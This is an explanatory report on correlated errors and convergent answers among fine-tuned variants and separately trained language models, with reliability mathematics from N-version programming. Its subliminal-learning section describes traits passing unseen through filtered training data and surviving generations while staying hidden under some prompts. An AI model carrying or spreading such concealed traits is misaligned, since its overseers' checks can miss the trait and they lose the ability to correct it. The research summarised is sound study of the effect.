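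## Fine-tuned variants of one base model

Besides the variants trained on engineering reports and on the minutes of residents' meetings, an office might train a third on insurers' flood claim files. All three start from the same weights, so they begin with the same knowledge and errors. Further training can then change their preferences, style and specialist skills. Chance also affects the results, because each training run takes its examples in a different random order.

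Fine-tuning often changes very little of the model. In *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), a cheap and common method, the developer leaves each original table of weights W₀ fixed and trains two much smaller tables, A and B, whose product adjusts it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The *rank* r sets the size of the small tables A and B, and α scales the adjustment. A table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns holds 16 million numbers, while A and B at rank 16 hold 128,000 in total, less than 1% as many. The residents' variant would learn what tenants object to, but minutes contain little about rainfall, so it would probably keep the base model's figure for the design storm.

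### Why variants stay close in weight space

Two sets of weights, θ₁ and θ₂, are like two points in a space with billions of dimensions. Every point on the straight line between them is also a working or broken model:

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂, with t running from 0 to 1

The *loss* measures how badly a model does on its task. If it stays low all along the straight line between two models' weights, the models are *linearly mode connected* and probably lie in the same low-loss region, or *basin*, as *Recyclable Tuning for Continual Pre-training* (2023) puts it.

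In 2017 and 2018, researchers found curved low-loss paths between trained networks. According to *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024), others showed by 2020 that the path can be straight if the networks share a short initial period of training. Fine-tuned variants share much more, since they have all of pretraining in common. For networks trained separately, *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that there is often a severe loss barrier at the midpoint of the straight line between them, unless someone first reorders the units of one network to match the other's. Without that step, units in the same position in the two networks are unrelated.

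Weight averaging relies on this closeness. Averaging the weights of models fine-tuned on the same task often improves performance, and averaging models fine-tuned on different tasks can give one model that does all of them. An office that merged its three variants this way would replace three proposers with a single, more capable one.

Fine-tuned models do not always stay close to their parent. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) found that fine-tuning with a large learning rate, which makes larger weight updates, could break the straight low-loss path between a model and its pretrained parent. The fine-tuned model then ignored cues that the parent still relied on.

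### A hundred copies of BERT

Chance alone can make variants behave differently on unusual cases. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their accuracy on the standard test ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%.

The researchers then tested the copies on sentence pairs for which shortcuts such as matching words give the wrong answer. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although both contain the same words. On examples of this kind, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% across the copies, which differed only in the order of their training examples and the random starting values of the small final layer that gave the answer.

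*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding by Juneja and colleagues that fine-tuned copies that used sentence structure lay in one loss basin, while those that mostly matched words lay in another. So models with the same pretraining can learn different strategies, and a standard test may not reveal the difference. Five variants might estimate the cost of an ordinary floodwall equally well but give different answers when the river backs up through the drains.

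Even the best of the hundred copies missed a third of the swapped sentences, which suggests that they all shared a weakness to some degree. BERT is old and small, and judging sentence pairs is very different from planning, so current models probably wouldn't show a spread of the same size.

### How often variants miss the same questions

More recently, Yang and Chen (2026) studied how much a developer gains by testing many variants in private and submitting the best to a leaderboard, in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* This gain depends on how similar the variants' results are, so they trained families of variants and recorded which questions each one got right.

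They report a correlation between pairs of variants. It is 1 if two variants miss exactly the same questions and 0 if one variant's misses reveal nothing about the other's. If both variants are wrong on a share p of the questions and the correlation is ρ, the chance that the second is wrong on a question the first has missed is p + ρ(1 − p). For five variants of the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, that works out as follows if each is wrong 20% of the time:

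| Test | Correlation between variants | If one variant is wrong, chance that another is too |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent errors, for comparison | 0 | 20% |
| GSM8K, school maths problems | 0.40 | 52% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 0.94 | 95% |

On MMLU, a second variant adds almost nothing as a check on the first. Twelve families of variants on a public leaderboard showed a similar pattern. Their typical correlation ranged from 0.44 on GSM8K to 0.83 on TruthfulQA and HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. An outdated rainfall figure that many documents repeat is much like the misconceptions in TruthfulQA.

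This is probably because variants recall facts from their shared pretraining, whereas a maths problem takes several steps and a small change in weights can alter any of them. If so, some of the independence on GSM8K comes from random slips, which an office could also get by sampling one model twice.

Yang and Chen also calculated how strongly two models' overall leaderboard scores would correlate across redrawn sets of questions. The median correlation was 0.71 within the twelve families and 0.50 between models from different providers. They found the same ordering in an independent dataset from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), with 0.78 for versions of one organisation's model and 0.48 for models with different bases. Choosing another developer's model therefore lowers the correlation by about a third.

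The correlation between variants' scores also depends on the kind of further training. It was typically between 0.42 and 0.58 for variants that learned from example answers, compared with 0.81 for ten variants trained by direct preference optimisation. Yang and Chen explain the difference by saying that preference training changes the model very little. An office that gave five variants different sets of values might therefore get plans that argue for different things but contain the same errors.

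These figures depend on what one treats as random. When Yang and Chen resampled whole MMLU subjects instead of single questions, the score correlation in the Qwen2.5-1.5B family rose from 0.46 to 0.92. This suggests that variants tend to be weak in the same subjects, so if an office's base model is weak in hydrology, its variants may be too.

### Subliminal learning

Variants can also pass traits to one another through training data in which no reader could see those traits. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this in 2025 as *subliminal learning*, and *Nature* published a later version in 2026. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student often named the same animal when asked for its favourite.

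Cloud and colleagues' explanation starts from shared weights. In simplified form, write Δ for the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and J for the table recording how much each output on the number task moves when each weight moves. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about JΔ. A student with the same starting weights takes a small step of size η towards copying those outputs, which changes its weights by ηJᵀJΔ. Multiplying that change by the teacher's gives

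Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η|JΔ|²

This is a square, so it can't be negative. The student's weights move towards the teacher's or not at all, whatever the data are about. The argument doesn't hold if the student starts from different weights, because its outputs then differ from the teacher's in thousands of ways unrelated to the trait.

Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to pass traits between different base models, and several later experiments had similar results. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three animals in both directions between OLMo and Qwen models and found no transfer. Skills behave similarly. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that had learned to count letters wrote answers to general instructions. A student with the same base model, trained on those answers, improved at letter counting by 16.8 percentage points, and by 32.5 in a stronger version of the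 test. A student built on a different model, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

Other results show that a shared base isn't strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used the small open Pythia models, whose starting weights and order of pretraining text they could vary separately. They compared each student's probability of naming the animal with that of control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the trait.

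| What differed between teacher and student | Students above every control | Typical rise among those students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Order of pretraining text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both | 19% | 0.8 points |

The trait transferred in every condition, but far more weakly when the starting weights differed. Larger models show a similar gap. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats generated a million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on them named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, compared with a few percent for a Llama student. More data can make the weaker effect visible. According to *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), a Qwen teacher told to identify itself as GPT passed that identity to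 a Gemma student trained on 100,000 examples, even though the researchers had removed every mention of the name.

The effect is also fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that it was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared when all the weights were trained. It also needed the same standing instructions in training and testing. A Qwen student that had picked up a preference for wolves named them 50% of the time under its usual instructions and 13% with those instructions removed, against a baseline of 9%. Tang and colleagues did get transfer while training all the weights of a small Pythia model, so "artifact" is probably too strong, but an office still shouldn't assume that every trait spreads.

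Number lists are an unusual way to pass on a preference, and planning offices work in prose. Tang and colleagues cite two 2026 papers in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary text, even after the researchers had filtered it. Prose therefore seems to carry traits between unrelated models more easily than numbers do.

### Variants trained on one another's outputs

An office might well have one variant write training examples for the others. Suppose the engineering variant prefers floodwalls and writes 10,000 worked cost tables for the residents' variant, and someone deletes every table that mentions a wall. Subliminal learning suggests that the preference could still pass to the residents' variant, since the two share a base model.

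In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested how long such a trait lasts. They trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls and had it write number sequences. They then trained a fresh copy of the base model on those sequences and had it write new ones for the next copy, repeating this for ten generations. The model trained to prefer owls mentioned them in every reply. The share fell to 56% in the first generation and 21% in the tenth, while the base model never mentioned owls in 300 replies.

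A test of the tenth generation could easily miss the trait. The students never mentioned owls when Qwen's default instructions were removed, and they mentioned them in only 3 of 180 replies when the researchers told them they were ChatGPT. Yet their internal activations still leaned in the teacher's direction on every prompt. An office that checked its residents' variant with one persona prompt could therefore find no bias, then use the variant with another prompt that brings the bias back.

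The three chains were favourable cases, because Vo and colleagues chose two of the teachers based on how much of their output passed the filter. A liking for owls is also much simpler than a mistaken belief about rainfall. Still, it is safer to train each variant on human-written documents, or on the output of a model with a different base, and to expect some leakage in the latter case.

### Training variants to use different strategies

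So far, the differences between variants have mostly been accidental. Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025) create them deliberately in *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*. They sort the training examples by strategy, then either train a specialist model on each group or train one model with a strategy label in front of each example. At test time, they divide the attempts equally among the specialists or labels.

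Suppose a problem yields to only one of two strategies, and that strategy works half the time. An ordinary model leans heavily towards one strategy on each problem, say 98% to 2%, and is as likely to lean the wrong way as the right way. With ten attempts, the chance of at least one success depends on how they are divided:

| Division of ten attempts | Chance that at least one succeeds |
| --- | --- |
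| The model leans 98% to 2%, either way | 55% |
| The model picks evenly at random each time | 94% |
| Five attempts for each strategy | 97% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from preventing a model from favouring one kind of solution. Wu and colleagues found this tendency in Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines numbers such as 10, 10, 4 and 6 to reach a target such as 16. A solver can follow one line of calculation to its end before trying another (depth-first search) or explore many lines side by side (breadth-first search). Models trained on both kinds of solution tended to favour one on any given puzzle, even when the training data contained equal numbers of each.

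With 1,024 attempts per puzzle, separate specialists raised the success rate by up to 8%, and by up to 20% on puzzles that only one of the two searches could usually solve. Randomly splitting the training data into two groups sometimes helped, but never more than splitting it by strategy.

The researchers then fine-tuned models on maths solutions from two different teachers. Training a separate model on each teacher's solutions and dividing the attempts between the models worked better than using the better teacher alone, while mixing the solutions gave no improvement. On a hard competition test, this approach needed 256 attempts with a 7-billion-parameter model to match what ordinary training achieved with 1,024. When the strategies were unlabelled, automatically grouping the examples by how each would change the model's weights worked almost as well. This grouping scored 98.7% on a combined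 measure of precision and recall for identifying which teacher had written each solution.

Specialists did better than labels on Countdown, but labels generally did better on maths, where Wu and colleagues think sharing knowledge between strategies helps. Shared knowledge presumably includes shared errors, so the approach that solves problems better may produce less independent proposals.

All of these gains depend on a checker that can spot the right attempt, which a council doesn't have for flood plans. It can still benefit from variants that estimate the same figure by different methods. If one works out the design storm from rain-gauge statistics and another from the heights of past floods, a large gap between their answers gives the engineers a reason to look at both.

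### Which mistakes variants share

Fine-tuned variants make partially independent mistakes, and the degree of independence depends on whether their further training affected the source of the mistake. In the earlier example of two drafters and ten figures, each drafter was wrong 5% of the time on eight figures and 80% of the time on the two outdated ones. Across all ten, both were wrong on the same figure 13% of the time.

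If the two drafters are variants trained on residents' minutes and on engineering reports that use the old rainfall table, that number hardly changes. Now suppose the engineering variant trains on current gauge readings and recent bills instead, and its error rate on the two outdated figures drops to 5%. Both variants are then wrong on the same figure only 1% of the time:

(8 × 0.05 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.80 × 0.05) / 10 = 0.01

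That is as low as it would be if the two variants' errors were fully independent, even though the variants still share nearly all of their pretraining. The residents' variant is no more accurate than before, but its two outdated figures now usually differ from the other variant's figures.

An office can fine-tune variants on different documents so that they don't all share the same mistakes about a method, a preference or a fact that the documents cover. Every variant still keeps the base model's popular misconceptions and its weakness in subjects that the documents leave out. Training with different random seeds might make the variants differ on some of these, as it did with BERT, but nobody can choose which ones. An office also has no particular reason to collect newer rainfall readings for one of its variants if it doesn't know its rainfall table is out of date.

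## How alike the proposals of separately trained models are

Most researchers who have compared models from different developers find that the models' answers are more alike than people's answers, even though separately trained models don't inherit a parent model's habits as fine-tuned variants do. The researchers disagree about how much of that similarity is in the ideas.

### The Artificial Hivemind study

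Several of the experiments described earlier took their prompts from Infinity-Chat, a collection that Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) built in *Artificial Hivemind*. They took 37,426 short English requests that people had sent to GPT-4 from a public archive of chat logs, and had GPT-4o pick out the ones with many acceptable answers, which left about 26,000. More than half of these ask for creative content, and about 15% ask for ideas, the category closest to a request for a flood plan.

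They then gave 100 of these requests to more than 70 models, 25 of which they report in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times, at a temperature of 1 and top-p of 0.9. The average embedding similarity among a model's 50 answers to a request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. They also tried a temperature of 2 with min-p sampling, which drops tokens that are much less likely than the top one, and 61% of the pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8.

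The average similarity between two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. It was 0.82 for DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen-max, and 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, although three separate companies made these models. When asked to describe a line of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page, which is less surprising because they come from one developer.

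The Vendi score converts these similarities into an effective number of distinct drafts. If every pair among five drafts had a similarity of 0.9, which is typical of the more repetitive cases within one model, the five would count as 1.5 distinct drafts. At 0.82 they would count as 1.8, and at 0.71 as 2.4. Using five developers' models seems to help, but it adds less than one distinct draft.

The best-known example is the request "Write a metaphor about time". When Jiang and colleagues plotted the embeddings of 1,250 answers from 25 models in two dimensions, they saw two main clusters. Answers in the larger cluster compared time to a river, and those in the smaller one compared it to a weaver.

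Among the 1,250 pooled answers to each request, the 50 most alike came from about eight different models on average. If every model had its own way of answering, all 50 would have come from one model.

For scale, Jiang and colleagues note that answers paired at random from the whole pool had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. They caution that this is not a matched baseline for answers to the same prompt. Two random answers usually respond to different requests, so one may describe a phone case and the other a new religion. Any two sensible answers to the same request would be far more alike, regardless of which models wrote them.

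### How much of the similarity is in the ideas

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, looked for a better baseline by measuring the similarity of pairs of answers that gave different ideas for the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They used answers from 43 models, which Jiang and colleagues had shared, and identified different ideas in two ways, by clustering the answers' embeddings and by having a language model label each answer's main idea.

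| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share of pairs above 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different requests | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (labelled by a model) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same request, different ideas (clustered) | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same request and same model, min-p sampling (Jiang and colleagues) | | 61% |

Most of the difference between 0.11 and 0.8 therefore comes from answering the same request in the same language at about the same length. There is still a real effect, because pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

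Similarity between models ranges from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models that usually had different ideas would score about as low as the bottom of that range, and the top suggests that models often have the same idea. Five plans with five different ideas might score only about 2.4 for variety, so separate models have little room to look varied when measured with embeddings. But the baseline for different ideas comes from models' answers, which may share a writing style, so it could be too high.

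Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model record what each answer compared time to. In the shared answers, 90% used a river, 4.5% a thief and 3.3% weaving, though some answers gave several metaphors. In fresh answers from 15 newer models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80.5% used a river. So the original description of two clusters was wrong, but the answers were more concentrated than two equal clusters would be.

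If five models each write one metaphor for time, and each has an 85% chance of choosing the river (its share among the newer answers that gave only one metaphor), all five would choose it in about 45% of cases. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, and a flood brief may allow more variety.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) measured similarity without embeddings. It asked 105 models from more than twenty developers for one-word answers to 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", eight times each, and counted exact matches, so similar phrasing couldn't make the answers look more alike than they were. Oak made up 95% of the trees and hammer 95% of the tools. Asked to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. In the median category, the most common answer made up 58% of responses. The models agreed less in categories with no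 standard example, such as virtues, where the most common answer, honesty, made up only 23%.

Models that avoided the top answer tended to choose the same alternative. Of the condiments named other than ketchup, 91% were mustard. When Parikh asked 44 of the models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan. *IDEAFix* (2026) reports a similar result for longer proposals. Creative prompts made individual ideas more novel, but the solutions from different models still leaned heavily towards digital technology. If the office asks five developers' models for an unusual flood plan, several of them may propose the same one.

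### Models compared with people

If most people would also compare time to a river, models that do so are reproducing a human habit. Jiang and colleagues didn't collect human answers for comparison, and Schaeffer and colleagues abandoned a small attempt to collect them because they suspected that most of their paid participants had used a language model.

Wenger and Kenett had already made a similar comparison in *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), giving three creativity tests to 102 people and 22 models. The tests were the Alternative Uses Task; Forward Flow, which asks for a chain of up to 20 words, each prompted by the one before; and the Divergent Association Task, which asks for ten words as unrelated to each other as possible. The main comparison used one model from each of seven developers, so that no family counted twice. They embedded each respondent's whole list and calculated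 the distance between every two respondents as one minus the similarity of their embeddings.

| Average distance between two respondents | Models | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alternative Uses Task | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Forward Flow | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Divergent Association Task | 0.67 | 0.82 |

Individually, the models' answers were about as original as people's. On alternative uses, the average originality score was 0.71 for models and 0.70 for people. A person testing one model at a time would probably not notice that the models had much the same ideas.

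Wenger and Kenett worried that longer answers made the models look alike, so they reworded the prompt until the lengths roughly matched people's. They also ran a stricter comparison of only one-word uses, in which the distance was 0.71 for models and 0.85 for people. The gap was half as large as before but still clear. They conclude that the difference is in substance, which seems right, though this comparison suggests that answer format accounted for some of the original gap.

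The most important test for the planning office may be a smaller one that compared models from one family with models from different developers. On the alternative uses task, the average distance was 0.441 between five Llama models and 0.445 between models from unrelated families. The Llama models came in several sizes, so they were not simply fine-tuned variants of one model. The result suggests that changing the developer adds little variety beyond what one developer's range offers, but the test had very little statistical power and could easily have missed a modest difference.

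Instructions had a larger effect. When the system prompt asked for bold, original answers and promised $200 for the top score, the distance between models rose from 0.46 to 0.58, still well below the 0.74 between people. Even a prompt that asked for bland, generic answers raised it slightly, to 0.49.

Parikh also found less variety among models than among people. He compared the models' answers with the first examples that American students gave for each category in a survey from around 2004. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of 20 categories, and the top answer's average share was 69% for models and 36% for students. In the 14 categories with full human data, the effective number of different answers was 2.2 for the 105 models, counting only each model's most frequent answer, and 8.9 for the students. The students came from one country and one age group,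 so a broader sample of people would probably have varied more.

These averages don't show how much each extra model adds. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, tested this with five open models from three developers. They measured what share of human answers had at least one model answer close by in an embedding space. On the alternative uses task, the share averaged 50% for a single model at a temperature of 1, compared with 89% for an equally large group of other people. Pooling the models' answers raised the share, but each added model contributed less, and all five together still had a lower share than the group of people. The models also tended to miss the less typical human answers, which are the most likely to include a plan that nobody in the office had thought of. These models were small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and leading models might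 do better.

### Whether models are becoming more alike

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, studied 68 models that 12 providers released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model did the Alternative Uses Task for ten objects and answered the 100 Infinity-Chat requests, once each. They divided the release dates into nine periods and compared models from different providers within each period.

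On alternative uses, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the earliest period to below 0.40 in the latest. On Infinity-Chat it fell less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32, mostly since 2025. To check that no single model caused the trend, the researchers repeatedly drew one model per provider in each period and fitted a line to each draw. All 1,000 lines sloped downwards on both tests.

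The direction of the change is convincing, but its size on alternative uses is less certain. Patel and colleagues embedded each model's whole list of uses and didn't control for its length. Wenger and Kenett found that a prompt that drew longer uses from the models reduced the distance between the models from 0.46 to 0.43. If newer models write longer lists, part of the decline on alternative uses could come from length. The decline on Infinity-Chat is too small for people in an office to notice.

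The models' one-word answers in Parikh's study show no general trend. He scored each model by how surprising its answers are, given all the other models' answers. The score is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the share of the other models' answers that match, slightly adjusted so that a unique answer doesn't score infinity. Each extra point means a model's answers are typically half as common among the others.

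Newer GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models scored lower than older ones, meaning that they were more conventional. Claude models' scores also fell until Opus 4.5, which scored 1.00, the lowest of all 105 models. Some later Claude models moved away from the consensus, and Sonnet 5.5 scored 1.98. Across six major providers, the decline was no longer statistically significant once Parikh compared small models with small models and flagships with flagships. An office choosing models for variety would do better to check how particular models answer than to assume that older ones differ more.

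### Why separately trained models converge

Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and contamination from other models' outputs as possible explanations, but they tested neither. Later experiments give some evidence about four candidate causes, but no experiment isolates a cause across developers, because that would require pretraining several large models that differ in only one respect.

Overlapping web text is the most obvious possible explanation for the similarity. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested base models from three developers (Llama 3.1, OLMo 3 and Qwen3), each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They prompted each model to complete a metaphor after the words "Sure! Happy to help." All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. Llama compared time to a river in 87% of completions, while OLMo and Qwen compared it to a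 thief in 85% and 76%. The models therefore shared many of their favourite metaphors, though not all, before any post-training.

Parikh found the same pattern in four base models. When he compared the probabilities they gave to about six popular answers per category, each ranked the 105 models' top answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Word counts don't explain this, because if models named things in proportion to how often the words appear in text, the top answer would take about 12% on average, and it took 63%. Models may instead learn which example writers treat as typical, such as oak for trees. Several developers' models could learn in the same way that a floodwall is the typical flood defence.

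Another possible cause is *distillation*, in which developers train a model on another model's outputs. The Olmo 3 models lost much of their variety when they were trained to copy example answers, and Parikh's measurements show that a model's answers also become more like other models' at this stage. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers that matched the 105 models' most common answer rose from 23% in the base model to 54% after this stage, and later training barely changed it. Some of that rise comes from the model learning to answer questions at all.

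The base version of that model never produced the word "serendipity" in 199 attempts, but after the copying stage the model produced it 14% of the time. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million training examples. In some of them, a simulated random-word tool returns it more often than any other word, which suggests that a model can learn to repeat a quirk of generated data. But the two smaller series of models that Parikh tested never produced the word under the same prompt.

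Fortier and colleagues argue that copying mostly reveals preferences that a base model already has. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about a thousand examples, including a single metaphor for each of five topics. When that metaphor was already the model's favourite, it rose to between 48% and 92% of the model's answers. A metaphor comparing time to a sandwich had no effect, and the model adopted an implausible comparison only after the researchers repeated it five to seven times. Distillation uses millions of examples, though, so a student model's training data could repeat its teacher's habits far more often. Patel and colleagues say that their study can't account for distillation between providers or for shared training data.

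Copying probably does more than similar preference training to make models' answers alike, at least in open models. In Fortier and colleagues' tests on the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 families, answers were already very similar after the copying stage, and later stages made them only slightly more so. Leading closed models may go through much heavier preference training, but the evidence for them is indirect. In Parikh's data, models from major American developers scored 1.54 on average, while lightly trained and role-play models tended to score higher. DeepSeek's v3-0324 scored 1.61 and its v3.2 scored 3.23. Both come from the same pretraining run, so post-training alone can make a model conventional or unusual.

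Jiang and colleagues found a way that reward models could push different developers' models towards the same answers. They collected 25 human ratings for each of hundreds of answers and compared them with scores from reward models and from language models acting as judges. The automatic scores matched the average human ratings less well among answers that people liked about equally. A reward model may therefore arbitrarily prefer one of two equally good plans, and training then magnifies the difference, as it did with the floodwall. If several developers' reward models share the same arbitrary preference, their aligned models will converge. Jiang and colleagues didn't test whether reward models share such preferences.

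The last possible explanation for the similarity is a shared assistant style. Without the cheerful opening, the base models in Fortier and colleagues' experiment gave more varied metaphors, including one that compared time to a rubber band. The opening contains no information about time, so it probably works like a persona prompt, evoking the assistant character that many developers train towards. Tone and layout seem to matter less. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to different requests, two answers from one model were hardly more alike than two from different models, with similarity scores of 0.111 and 0.109.

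Reasoning can also make an assistant's answers more typical. Parikh found that turning reasoning off raised the average score of 25 models from 1.54 to 2.10 and made 22 of them less conventional. An office could get more unusual suggestions by turning reasoning off while it collects ideas and back on to work out the plans.

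## When different-looking proposers make the same mistakes

Similar answers to open requests don't show whether models also make the same mistakes, since two models aren't making a mistake by both comparing time to a river. The oldest evidence on shared failures comes from safety-critical software. In *N-version programming*, which engineers proposed in the 1970s, several teams separately write the same program, a computer runs every version on each input, and the system uses the majority's output. Some systems of the 1980s used only two versions. The Airbus A310's flap control system disconnected if the outputs of its two programs differed by too much, and railway signals around Gothenburg turned red if their two programs disagreed. Neither safeguard catches a mistake that both programs make, because their outputs still agree.

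### The same program, written 27 times

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of one program without discussing it with each other. The program read simulated radar data, checked 15 mostly geometric conditions and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more random inputs. A version failed on an input if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a trusted reference program.

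Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once.

Versions written at different universities still failed on the same inputs. One Virginia version failed 71 times, each time on an input where the same two California versions also failed. Another Virginia version failed together with a California version 325 times, when about two shared failures would be expected if they had failed independently at their separate rates.

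One of the shared faults was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer forgot the second case. Knight and Leveson attributed this to a poor grasp of geometry, not to the instructions. They suggested that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, and that testing may catch unique slips more easily than common misconceptions. If so, critics who correct a set of flood plans might remove the unique errors and leave the shared ones.

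The programmers were students, and Shape of Code notes that later experiments had much lower error rates. But the version by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other versions.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that groups of three versions that took a majority vote were still about ten times as reliable on average as single versions, although some groups were less reliable than some single versions.

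### Why separate work fails together

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already explained how this can happen. Let θ(x) be the chance that a proposer of one kind fails on task x. In the paper, a kind is a population of programmers. For a planning office, it could be one model with a fixed prompt and settings, where each fresh run is a new draw from the population.

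Separate runs don't influence each other, so the chance that two of them both fail on task x is θ(x)². Averaging over all tasks gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E[θ]² is the rate at which both proposers would fail if their failures were independent, and Var(θ) measures how much difficulty varies from task to task. A variance is never negative, so two proposers of one kind fail together at least that often, and exactly that often only if every task is equally hard. The extra joint failures come from tasks that are hard for both.

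Suppose a flood plan contains many figures and one in ten is hard. A proposer gets a hard figure wrong 60% of the time and any other figure 5% of the time. Its average failure rate is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.105. If the drafts' errors were independent, two drafts would both be wrong on 0.105², or 1.1%, of the figures. The true rate is 0.1 × 0.6² + 0.9 × 0.05², or 3.8%. All five drafts would be wrong on 0.8% of the figures, about 600 times as often as if their errors were independent.

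It also limits what voting can do. The table gives the chance that more than half of the drafts are wrong on a figure:

| Number of drafts | If errors were independent | Drafts from one kind of proposer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| 3 | 3.1% | 7.1% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 6.9% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 7.1% |
| Very many | 0% | 10.0% |

Adding drafts makes the vote more accurate on easy figures but less accurate on hard ones, where most drafts are wrong. Eckhardt and Lee found the same effect in their examples, where adding versions helped up to a point and then hurt.

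### Two kinds of proposer

In 1989, Littlewood and Miller extended the model to versions developed by different methods, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. If proposers of kind A fail on task x with probability θA(x) and those of kind B with probability θB(x), then

P(A and B both fail) = E[θA] · E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if tasks that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. Two proposers of different kinds can therefore fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, but two proposers of the same kind cannot.

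Suppose A and B have the failure rates from the example, and half of A's hard figures are also hard for B. Then 5% of figures are hard for both, 10% are hard for only one, and 85% are hard for neither. Both fail on 2.3% of figures (0.05 × 0.36 + 0.10 × 0.03 + 0.85 × 0.0025). If they share no hard figures, both fail on 0.8% (0.20 × 0.03 + 0.80 × 0.0025).

| Two proposers | Both wrong | If one is wrong, chance that the other is too |
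| --- | --- | --- |
| One kind | 3.8% | 36% |
| Two kinds, half of the hard figures shared | 2.3% | 22% |
| Independent errors | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Two kinds, no hard figures shared | 0.8% | 8% |

*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes the one-kind result as the worst case. Because (θA − θB)² can't be negative, θAθB is never more than the average of θA² and θB². A mixed pair therefore fails together no more often than the two single-kind pairs do on average.

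Two different proposers can both be wrong more often than two drafts from the better one. Suppose the same figures are hard for A and B, and B gets 90% of the hard figures wrong and 10% of the rest. A and B are then both wrong on 5.9% of the figures, compared with 3.8% for two drafts from A. An office that adds a weak model only to have one from a second developer could make joint failures more common.

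### Personas and separate models in these terms

Sampling one model twice with the same prompt is exactly the one-kind case. Two separately trained models are two kinds, and the office can't determine from the formula how large their covariance is.

Two personas on one model also count as two kinds, because a prompt changes the probability of each answer. But if the personas change only the scheme and the wording, θ is the same for both, and they are both wrong on 3.8% of the figures, just like two samples.

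But a persona can also shift θ. Suppose a hydrologist prompt makes the model more likely to recall recent rainfall data, so that it gets only 30% of the hard figures wrong. The persona and the plain model would then both be wrong on 2.0% of the figures, slightly less than the two models that share half of their hard figures. If the persona instead raised the failure rate on hard figures to 80%, both would be wrong on 5.0%. A well-chosen persona could therefore reduce shared errors as much as changing developers, but the office would have to measure θ to know whether a given persona does.

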